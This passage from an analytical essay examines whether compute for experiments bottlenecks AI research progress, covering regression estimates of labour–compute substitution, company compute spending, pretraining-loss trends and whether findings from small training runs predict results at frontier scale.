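Training compute is now on both sides of the regression. If headcount were unrelated to prices and training compute, the regression would give a coefficient of 1 on ln K_tra and 0 on ln(w/p), apart from noise. The estimate of σ would therefore be zero whatever its true value, because only headcount can move it away from zero. The estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, companies had slightly more staff when wages were high relative to compute prices, and it contains no information about how many experiments they ran.

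Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute changed a lot. If companies ran fewer near-frontier experiments as these became more expensive, the true σ is higher than the estimate. If they ran more, a correct regression would give an even more negative estimate, which would cast doubt on the model itself.

The raw-compute estimate of σ, 2.58, also depends on the assumption but is harder to overturn. It would fall to 1 only if research compute had shrunk 38-fold relative to training compute for every tenfold rise in the relative price of labour.

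The assumption also weakens a reason for preferring the near-frontier version. When Whitfill and Wu first posted the analysis online, they said they would choose that version if they had to pick one. They argued that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on prices, but the coefficient changed a great deal. However, when research compute is training compute divided by three, adding training compute would change the coefficient even if raw compute were the right input. The paper repeats the argument but no longer states a preference.

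### What companies spent on experiments

Later spending figures suggest that one third is far too low. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* starts from the same reports, which put OpenAI's training compute at $3 billion and its research compute at $1 billion. The $1 billion was one year's accounting charge for spending spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the ratio of research to training spending two thirds.

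Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI adds the two together. It then estimates the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. The final runs total about $500 million, so most of the $3 billion for "training" must have been spent on something else.

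Whitfill and Wu also took their training figures from released models, so they applied a ratio from OpenAI's broad accounting category to figures that cover only final runs, a much narrower category. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its R&D compute as on final runs. (Cheryl Wu is an author of both papers.) The estimated multiple was about three at MiniMax and seven at Z.ai. Experiments account for only part of that other spending, so these multiples are upper limits for experiments.

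A reader of the early version found the same problem by comparing the cost the method implies with reported spending. The method implies that OpenAI's research compute was about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year in 2023 and 2024, which would cost roughly $30 million. OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu replied that a constant error would not bias σ. If true research compute was always 30 times their figure, the regression's constant would absorb the factor of 30. That is correct, so the gap between one third and nine does not by itself bias σ. But σ would be biased if the ratio of true compute to their figure varied with prices. Whitfill and Wu agreed that the discrepancy should make people less certain of the estimates.

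The ratio seems to change. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Even if the company spent as much on final runs in 2025 as in 2024, the ratio would have risen from about 9 to about 18.

The ratio is also hard to measure. MiniMax's final runs took 22.6% of its R&D compute spending, but only 12.2% if its Hailuo video models are excluded. Denain and Wu could estimate those models' training compute only to within a factor of ten. All these breakdowns also cover 2024 and 2025, while the regression requires data on how the ratio changed from 2014 onwards.

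### Whether companies buy the cheapest mix

The regressions also assume that companies balance their spending on staff and compute as the model requires. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. If so, Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader thought it actually spent 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of that ratio.

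Whitfill and Wu used the best figures they had, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. The ratio of salaries to research compute is then 0.7, and the gap is about 3.5-fold if the guesses about output are right.

More recent accounts also show more spending on compute than on staff. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs, but Anthropic's R&D compute was expected to cost $4.1 billion in 2025, compared with $2.9 billion for staff and everything else except serving customers. Compute therefore made up 75% of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at MiniMax, 72% at Z.ai and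 at least 59% at Anthropic, close to the range of 59% to 75% that Ho and Whitfill use.

These shares are weak evidence about σ, because a single year's split fits any σ with a suitable γ. They give a rough check on models that set σ to 1, in which each input's exponent should equal its share of spending. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute. A company that believed this equation and minimised its costs would spend 45% of its research budget on compute. Companies spend a larger share than that, so either the exponent is too low or they buy compute for reasons outside the model.

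The reader suggested several such reasons. Companies may get chips through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, on terms that do not reflect market prices. They may buy chips to earn revenue, or to have them ready for when AI can do the research. They pay staff largely in shares, whose value has risen several hundredfold since 2017. Managers can integrate only a limited number of new people a year, whatever the wage.

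A distortion that never changed would be absorbed into each company's constant term, but most of these distortions have grown since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Whitfill and Wu agreed that such changes would bias σ, and suggested using the previous year's headcount to account for the difficulty of hiring quickly.

Another objection would remain even with perfect data. A company could hire more researchers at the going wage, but it could not, at any wage, hire many who thought ten times faster than its best people. The regressions therefore measure how well a larger staff of ordinary researchers can replace compute, but automated researchers may be faster or better as well as more numerous. Whitfill and Wu accepted this objection, because their model treats all labour as identical.

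### Data that would repair the estimate

The most useful additional data would be yearly figures for the compute that several companies use for experiments, defined consistently and kept separate from final training runs. Counts of research staff alone would help nearly as much, because the near-frontier estimate is currently based entirely on headcount.

With such a record, the regression could also estimate the scale exponent, s, instead of assuming that experiments grow in proportion to training runs (s = 1). If a useful experiment needs compute in proportion to K_tra^s, the coefficient on ln K_tra becomes (1−σ) · s. A coefficient of 0.4 and a σ of 0.2 would then put s at 0.5, though a full version would also have to allow for software gains. The method fails when σ is close to 1, because the coefficient is then near zero for any s. In the existing data, the one-third assumption pushes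 the coefficient towards 1 and σ towards 0, so the estimate of s would be close to 1 whatever its real value.

Denain and Wu call stock-market filings their best source so far, and Anthropic has since filed. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. These figures separate R&D from serving customers, but the regression requires a breakdown of spending within R&D. Anthropic's compute spending is also growing very fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

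These better accounts are becoming available just as headcount stops being a good measure of labour. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research work before 2025, and left out 2024 in one check because they considered that year borderline. By August 2026, AI systems were doing about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level human supervision. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive in this way, their company has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute for them. Compute per employee would then rise for a reason unrelated to prices. Because compute is getting cheaper at the same time, this rise could look like substitution of compute for labour in a regression.

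Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. That would remove the need to assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and compute. But experiments with small budgets cannot show whether the discoveries work at frontier scale, and few organisations have enough compute to test that.

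## Whether scarce large experiments have slowed past progress

If near-frontier experiments limit AI progress, progress should have slowed when they became scarcer. Tom Davidson argues that they have been getting scarcer for a decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. That left enough compute for fewer experiments that each used, say, 1% as much as a frontier run. Yet Davidson sees no slowdown in algorithmic progress over that time, contrary to what the bottleneck view implies.

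The predicted slowdown is large if experiments and labour are strong complements. With λ at 0.5, a tenfold drop in the number of near-frontier experiments makes progress about three times slower, not counting any further slowdown from ideas getting harder to find.

A threefold slowdown in A's growth might have gone unnoticed, because Epoch AI's 80% interval for A's current growth runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year.

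Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a bias that could hide a slowdown. Some algorithms bring larger gains in larger training runs, so a company that keeps scaling up will measure more software progress than it would have made at a fixed scale. In an example with invented numbers, a company uses 10^25 operations to train its 2025 model and 3 × 10^25 to train its 2026 model. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new algorithms appear about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the measured gain would then have come from the larger run. Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months. It could be much larger if the algorithms compared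 were a decade apart.

One test at a fixed scale found a modest pace of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year, compared with estimates of threefold or more at the frontier. Companies' unpublished methods could also explain the difference.

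### One company's experiments

A reader of Davidson's analysis replied that the history fits the bottleneck view if we count experiments within a company. Suppose OpenAI used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million. In both periods, it could have spent an extra 50% on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the final run. The cost of each experiment would have risen from $1,000 to $100,000, but there would still be 500 of them. The reader accepted that the field as a whole might be running fewer such experiments, and that companies now share less of what they learn.

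Davidson answered that companies seemed to have scaled their largest runs faster than their total compute. Davidson guessed that the biggest runs took far less than 10% of OpenAI's compute in 2015, and that this was no longer true. Davidson was not confident in this claim, and later spending estimates don't support it well. All of OpenAI's final training runs together took about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, and the share probably fell in 2025.

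The premise holds up better for the world as a whole, at least until 2023. Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the modern boom in neural networks, took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train, and that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Frontier training compute therefore grew a little over fivefold a year. If the world's stock of AI chips grew threefold a year over that period (a rough guess, especially for the early years), the number of near-frontier experiments it could support fell several hundredfold.

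AlexNet was trained on two consumer graphics cards. The largest runs of 2012 were so small relative to the world's hardware that a researcher who wanted to run 1,000 experiments at that scale would probably have run out of time and money before the world ran out of chips. The number of such experiments the world's hardware could support may therefore have fallen several-hundredfold without slowing anyone down. This is a serious weakness in the worldwide version of Davidson's argument. The company-level version remains, but the data for it are thin.

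### Compute outgrew the workforce

Ryan Greenblatt made a related argument that needs no assumption about run sizes. In the 13 years after AlexNet, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour at the frontier grew by three or perhaps four. If the two were complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck during that time.

The earlier CES curve gives an estimate of how much extra researchers would have helped in 2012, assuming that labour and compute matter equally today and that compute per unit of labour has risen by a factor of 10^4.5 since then. With σ at 0.83, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by 8%, compared with 40% for a doubling today. With σ at 0.5, the 2012 doubling would have raised it by about 0.002%. Greenblatt doubts that extra researchers at the time of AlexNet would have achieved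 almost nothing.

Greenblatt also argued that companies had about 100 times less compute three or four years earlier, and that more labour would surely still have helped them. If so, a company today could add about 100 times as much labour before compute became as scarce relative to labour as it was then. In the CES function, scaling both inputs 100-fold scales research effort 100-fold. So a sceptic who thinks compute and labour are complements has to explain why a very large speed-up isn't possible now.

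Parker Whitfill objected that Greenblatt had left out prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and one can estimate σ from a rising ratio only by comparing the rise with that change in price.

That is correct, but it doesn't justify the claim that labour and raw compute are strong complements. If σ were 0.5, a cost-minimising company would raise its compute per researcher by a factor of 10^4.5 only if compute became a billion times cheaper relative to labour. Chip prices have not fallen by anything close to that. Whitfill and Wu's own estimate of σ for raw compute is well above 1, which is consistent with Greenblatt on this point.

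Davidson found Greenblatt's argument compelling against the simple version of the bottleneck view, and raised the lowest ρ that seemed plausible in that version to about −0.2. The argument is weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown by many orders of magnitude. Davidson guessed that it had stayed about the same over the past decade or shrunk a little. Labour grew perhaps 100-fold, or only tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With ρ at −0.4 (σ of about 0.71), tenfold growth in labour makes experiments more of a bottleneck but does not make labour useless. If labour and experiments matter equally today, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by 0.5%, compared with about 0.7% a decade ago.

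This fits the modest change in the ratio but is hard to reconcile with the pace of progress. On those figures, research effort rose only about fourfold in ten years. If A grew threefold a year, it rose about 59,000-fold over the same period. The returns to research effort, r, would then have to be about 8. That is far above the estimates of between 1 and 2 that modellers usually cite, and it would mean that ideas were hardly getting harder to find.

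A defender of the near-frontier view can accept an r that high, but a high r makes the fizzle much more gradual. With σ at 0.71, unlimited labour could multiply the pace of progress by at most 5.7. If r is 8, the growth rate then falls by only about a quarter for each tenfold improvement in software. After a thousandfold improvement, progress would still be more than twice as fast as before automation. The calculation depends on Davidson's rough guess about labour, and a slower past pace of software progress would give a lower r. But someone who uses near-frontier experiments to explain past progress can't also keep the steep diminishing returns that modellers estimated with other inputs.

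### Whether "frontier scale" is a real property

Greenblatt also questioned why the size of today's largest run should matter, since the goal is to find algorithms that work at whatever scale automated AI research or superintelligence turns out to need. Today's largest run matters only to the extent that it is close to that scale.

Another participant in the discussion replied that AI companies test ideas near the scale they intend to use, because many ideas fail at that scale. The participant had no inside information, but guessed that companies usually show that new training algorithms work at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final run.

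Greenblatt answered that a strong version of this view, in which algorithms don't carry over to training runs 10 or 100 times larger, oddly implies that past algorithmic progress is irrelevant to a powerful AI system trained at that scale. Each generation of researchers would be making a different product instead of adding to a single stock of software efficiency. Some methods do become obsolete as scale grows, but companies still use the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, after an enormous increase in scale.

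The other participant agreed that gains accumulate, and said only that each new gain takes more resources. Chad Jones included a similar effect in a 1995 growth model, in which researchers "fish out" the easier discoveries first.

This concession matters for the models because the idea-production equation already has a parameter, φ, for ideas getting harder to find. If experiments have to grow because the easy ideas are gone, a modeller could lower φ or reduce the number of useful experiments, but doing both for the same reason would count the difficulty twice.

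Davidson defended the idea of a moving frontier by imagining that compute had grown as it did after 2012, but that nobody could run an experiment larger than AlexNet. Davidson argued that companies would eventually have had more compute than their researchers could plan experiments for, and extra chips would have stopped helping. On this account, extra chips kept helping because individual experiments got larger. Greenblatt replied that researchers could have used the chips for automated searches over a huge number of small designs. Davidson agreed that this changes things, but was unsure what the equivalent would be for a company with abundant labour and few chips.

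Greenblatt also suggested that a company could use smaller frontier training runs. Automated researchers could optimise everything for runs of about 10^25 operations, and do many experiments near that size, instead of building up to a run 1,000 times larger. Greenblatt estimated that the company would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Davidson thought this plausible. If progress is 100 times faster at one scale than at a scale ten times larger, a company has little reason to choose the larger one.

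### Faster progress without much larger runs

By the end of 2026, Anthropic seemed to be in roughly that position, whether or not it had chosen it for that reason. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took much less. These include models that advanced the frontier. The 10^26 figure is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At the old growth rate of fivefold a year, a frontier run in late 2026 would have been several hundred times larger than GPT-4's.

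Anthropic's spending on compute grew far more, with quarterly spending in late 2026 at about 90 times the 2023 rate. Chips also became cheaper per computation, so its training runs would have had to grow by even more than spending did, from around 10^24 operations (a twentieth of GPT-4's), to keep the number of near-frontier experiments it could run from rising. It seems likely that Anthropic could run more of these experiments in 2026 than in 2023.

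Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining loss for the first time. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, the stage in which it learns to do so. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. But compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

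Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should track progress by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and released OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of those figures (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

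The decline in Anthropic's loss accelerated less, by a factor of about 2.4. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for the company's best internal model in November 2026, or about 0.043 a year. Both rates depend on very few points.

Larger training runs may also explain OpenAI's break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commentary on METR's analysis, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may then have used its spare compute for a series of larger runs. gw considers this the null hypothesis, but doesn't claim that it definitely happened. METR fitted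 loss against date, not training compute, so the slope combines better software with any increase in run size.

Others have doubts about the measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. The curve also hardly moves in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI's o3 has a higher loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scores 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

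Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much capability improvement the loss does not measure. Among models with downloadable weights, capability scores at a fixed perplexity still rise about half as fast as the best open-weight scores do overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result may not carry over to the leading companies' models.

### What each view predicts for these years

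Progress did not slow on broader measures of capability either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. But capability scores reflect larger runs and new training methods as well as software efficiency. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds no acceleration in one of its four metrics.

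A speed-up with runs still below 10^26 operations does not count against the view that progress needs near-frontier experiments, because the number of these experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute. Two illustrative years show how the rules differ. In both, research compute grows fourfold and software efficiency threefold.

| Size of frontier runs | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments | Fixed-capability experiments |
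|---|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold | 4 times as many | 0.8 times as many | 12 times as many |
| Unchanged | 4 times as many | 4 times as many | 12 times as many |

When training runs stop growing, the number of experiments increases under every rule, so every rule allows faster progress. If anything, the near-frontier rule has the advantage, because it is the only one under which the halt makes experiments more plentiful than they would otherwise have been, so it alone predicts a change of pace.

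OpenAI's history loosely fits that prediction. Its training runs stopped growing while research continued for two years, and the results arrived together in 2026. On the near-frontier view, experiments were unusually plentiful in those years. But gw attributes the results to a backlog and larger runs, which would produce the same curve even if small experiments had been enough all along.

AI systems were also taking over more of the research labour, and extra labour raises the pace under any of the rules unless σ is close to zero. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes begun in 2024, nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains the recent acceleration. OpenAI's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have done so later simply because it adopted large-scale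 training for reasoning later. A new training method could cause such a speed-up, in which case the speed-up would not be evidence about how large experiments need to be.

More direct evidence on the cause exists, but most of it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

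## Whether findings from small runs hold at large scale

Researchers can study experiment size more directly than they can from company histories by training models at several sizes and checking whether results from the small ones predict results from the large ones. This work bears on whether an improvement helps more in larger training runs and whether small runs can reveal that it will, two questions that people often confuse. They are separate because a gain that triples with every hundredfold increase in compute is easy to predict if that pattern continues, while a gain that is the same at every scale can be hard to detect if small models give noisy results.

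### Gains that grow with the training run

An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that two such improvements account for most of the efficiency gained in pretraining over the past decade. One is the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The other is a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data.

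To measure the Transformer's advantage, they trained both designs on web text, at sizes from about 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each design. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), the Transformer's gain in the paper's first version was about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17.

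Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to the size of real training runs and added estimates for other improvements. The total efficiency gain was about 21,400-fold if training runs grew as they did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stayed at 10^18 operations. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, attributes 91% of the gains at 2 × 10^23 operations to the two scale-dependent improvements.

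A later revision has lower totals. It puts the Transformer's gain at 7.9-fold and 29-fold at two levels of loss. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of 2023, it puts the total gain at 3,360-fold, down from 21,400-fold partly because the calculation stops at a smaller run. Of that total, the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the better division of compute for 3.7, and everything else for only 2.6.

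"Everything else" is so small partly because improvements overlap. The team undid four later changes to the Transformer, including changes to how it tracks word order and how it rescales numbers between layers. Multiplied together, the separate gains would be 3.55-fold, but the measured combined gain was 1.33-fold and hardly changed with scale.

The weak point is the length of the extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the experiments stop below 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, while the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude further. In the revision, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the difference between the two designs' slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. There is fairly good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but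 not for how large it is at the frontier.

### What scale dependence means on fixed hardware

The 155-fold figure applies to compute frozen at 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of a 10^26-operation run. It is not a general estimate of the progress the field would have made if compute had stopped growing. If companies froze their training runs at 10^26 operations and then discovered a design with as great an advantage in slope as the Transformer's, they would get its full gain at that scale as soon as they adopted it. They would miss only the increase in that gain from larger runs.

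Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company keeps the same modern design and only enlarges its training runs at the historical rate, its measured efficiency still rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but does not rise relative to an ordinary Transformer.

Efficiency growth that comes from larger runs inflates estimates of r, as Chan and colleagues warn. If efficiency tripled each year and larger runs contributed a factor of 1.63, research contributed the remaining factor of 1.84, or 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. An r of 1.5 would then fall to about 0.8, low enough for progress to fizzle rather than explode even with unlimited experiments.

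Epoch AI points out an error in the other direction. Many estimates of r assume that efficiency triples each year, but Epoch AI's best guess is that it grows tenfold. Correcting both errors would raise an r of 1.5 to about 2.5. But much of the tenfold gain may come from better data and post-training, and nobody has measured how far those gains depend on scale. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear and leans towards expecting strong compute bottlenecks.

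Other improvements may also depend on scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, each word passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, which saves computation. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from this design. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20. In both studies the gain grows with compute, yet the larger figure comes from the smaller scale, so they disagree about its size. If the gain in 2023 was 7-fold rather than twofold, the revised total rises from 3,360 to about 11,800.

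Data filtering may look more useful in small runs than it is in large ones. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A lab that tested filtering only in small runs could discard text that would have improved its large model.

Forethought thinks scale dependence could count for or against a software intelligence explosion. The argument against is that past progress at constant compute was slower than the usual estimates imply, so future progress at constant compute probably will be too. Larger runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. A method with a 100-fold advantage beats a carefully tuned rival even if researchers implement it badly, while differences in tuning can hide a 1.2-fold advantage. If hardware were frozen, researchers could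 not use ever larger runs to identify good ideas.

The argument that scale dependence favours an explosion assumes that each scale has its own pool of useful algorithms. Past progress is then a weaker guide to the next pool, which could be much richer. Forethought gives the example of an explosion that begins after training runs have reached 10^32 operations, when researchers might find many algorithms that were useless at 10^27. Scale dependence may therefore matter most for timing, because it makes an explosion more plausible just after a large hardware expansion than after a long period without one.

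### Where researchers found the largest improvements

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) argued that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson's team divided improvements into "compute-independent" ones, whose benefits appear at small scale and continue or grow at larger scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help little or even do harm until the scale is large. They put the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention (which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs) in the compute-dependent group. They estimated that this group accounts for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

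The team also ran experiments on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain, while multi-query attention gave none. But the team trained models of only one size, and Josephson acknowledges that the classification is based partly on a reading of the literature.

A critic replied that researchers had first found all three of the largest advances in runs of about 10^19 operations, roughly seven orders of magnitude below the current frontier. The experiments also provided little evidence about compute dependence, because the only compute-dependent method the team tested was multi-query attention. That method is meant to save memory when a trained model runs, but the team measured its effect on training. An engineer can calculate the memory saving on paper for a model of any size.

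Gundlach and colleagues' results on the Transformer support the critic. Their fitted curves for the Transformer and the LSTM cross at about 10^13 operations, below the range they used for fitting, and the Transformer was already several times more efficient at 10^15. The Transformer is therefore compute-independent by Josephson's own definition. Their estimate of its enormous gain at the frontier is also extrapolated from tiny runs, so it would be odd to cite that estimate as evidence that tiny runs cannot reveal such gains.

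The critic conceded that these three advances may be unrepresentative. Large single advances are probably easier to find with little compute, and companies' current secrets may be much harder to predict from small runs. Companies also use later versions of the original ideas, and those versions took more compute to develop.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations. Grouped-query attention, a successor to multi-query attention, took 1.9 × 10^21, and DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts took 1.2 × 10^23. The last figure is about 3,000 times the Transformer's, but still less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for training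 GPT-4.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, or of spreading it over many chips, so nobody had to train a model to check the result. About half of the 36 would have been possible even if every project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

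Among innovations that took substantial compute, the amount used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), more slowly than frontier training compute, which grew about fivefold a year for most of that period. If software efficiency also tripled each year, the effective compute used for an innovation rose by about 0.75% for every 1% rise in effective frontier training compute. As an estimate of the scale exponent s, 0.75 would be high enough to prevent an explosion if experiments and labour are strong complements.

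It is a poor estimate of s, however. Barnett measured the compute researchers used rather than the compute they needed, and people with more chips tend to run larger experiments. The totals cover all the experiments in a paper, so they could also have grown because papers included more experiments. On the other hand, they leave out failed projects and most later checks at large scale, which someone who thinks large experiments are necessary would want to count.

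### Extrapolating from fitted curves

Scaling laws usually describe a model's loss. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest tends to fall as a power of compute, so on a graph with logarithmic scales it forms a straight line that researchers can fit to small runs and extend to larger ones.

In an invented example, a company compares an old method with a new one in runs of up to 10^20 operations. The fitted curves for reducible loss are 1.00 × c^(−0.05) for the old method and 1.10 × c^(−0.06) for the new one, where c is compute in units of 10^18 operations.

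| Operations | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 10^19 | 0.891 | 0.958 |
| 10^20 | 0.794 | 0.834 |
| 10^25 (predicted) | 0.447 | 0.418 |

The new method has a higher loss than the old one in all three experiments, so a company that picked the method with the lower loss would reject it. But the new method's loss falls faster as compute grows, and the curves cross at about 1.4 × 10^22 operations. At 10^25 operations, the old method would need 3.7 times as much compute to match it. The company could find this out from experiments no larger than a hundred-thousandth of the final run.

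A small measurement error could make this prediction wrong, though. If the new method's true exponent were 0.055 instead of 0.06, its reducible loss at 10^20 operations would be only about 2% higher than in the table, but the method would still be behind at 10^25. A difference of that size can easily come from an unlucky run or a badly chosen learning rate. The company could reduce the risk by repeating its small runs or adding one at 10^22, which would take only a thousandth of the compute of the final run.

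An early set of scaling laws failed in this way. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted such laws and advised companies to put most of any extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, a run that followed the earlier advice needed about 1.2 times as much compute as it should have at 10^20 operations, and about 7 times as much at 10^23.

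Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the original models and to details such as which parameters to count and how to start training. More careful small experiments might therefore have avoided some of the error, but the experiments that corrected it took about 10^23 operations, by Barnett's count.

### Tests in pretraining

The most systematic tests concern the choice of training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It then checked, for every pair of datasets, whether the one that was better for a small model was also better for the largest. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training each of these models took about a 44th of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter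 model.

Small models are useful even at 80% accuracy. If a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, a lab that relies on the small models gets 60% of the benefit of always choosing correctly, and it can make 44 times as many choices with the same compute. The share is probably higher than 60%, because the pairs that small models get wrong are likely to be those where the options differ little.

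The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes. For the same compute, none predicted the winner better than ranking the datasets at a single size. This is discouraging for efforts to detect crossing curves, at least with current methods and such a short range of scales.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the size of the model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses the same models, notes that small models' benchmark scores are noisy or no better than chance. Magnusson and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to the right answer, which can rise long before the model starts answering correctly. With that measure, they predicted the better dataset more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks, using 0.01% of the large model's compute. Other benchmarks, such as BoolQ, a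 set of yes-or-no questions, remained almost unpredictable until the experiments were nearly as big as the large model's training run.

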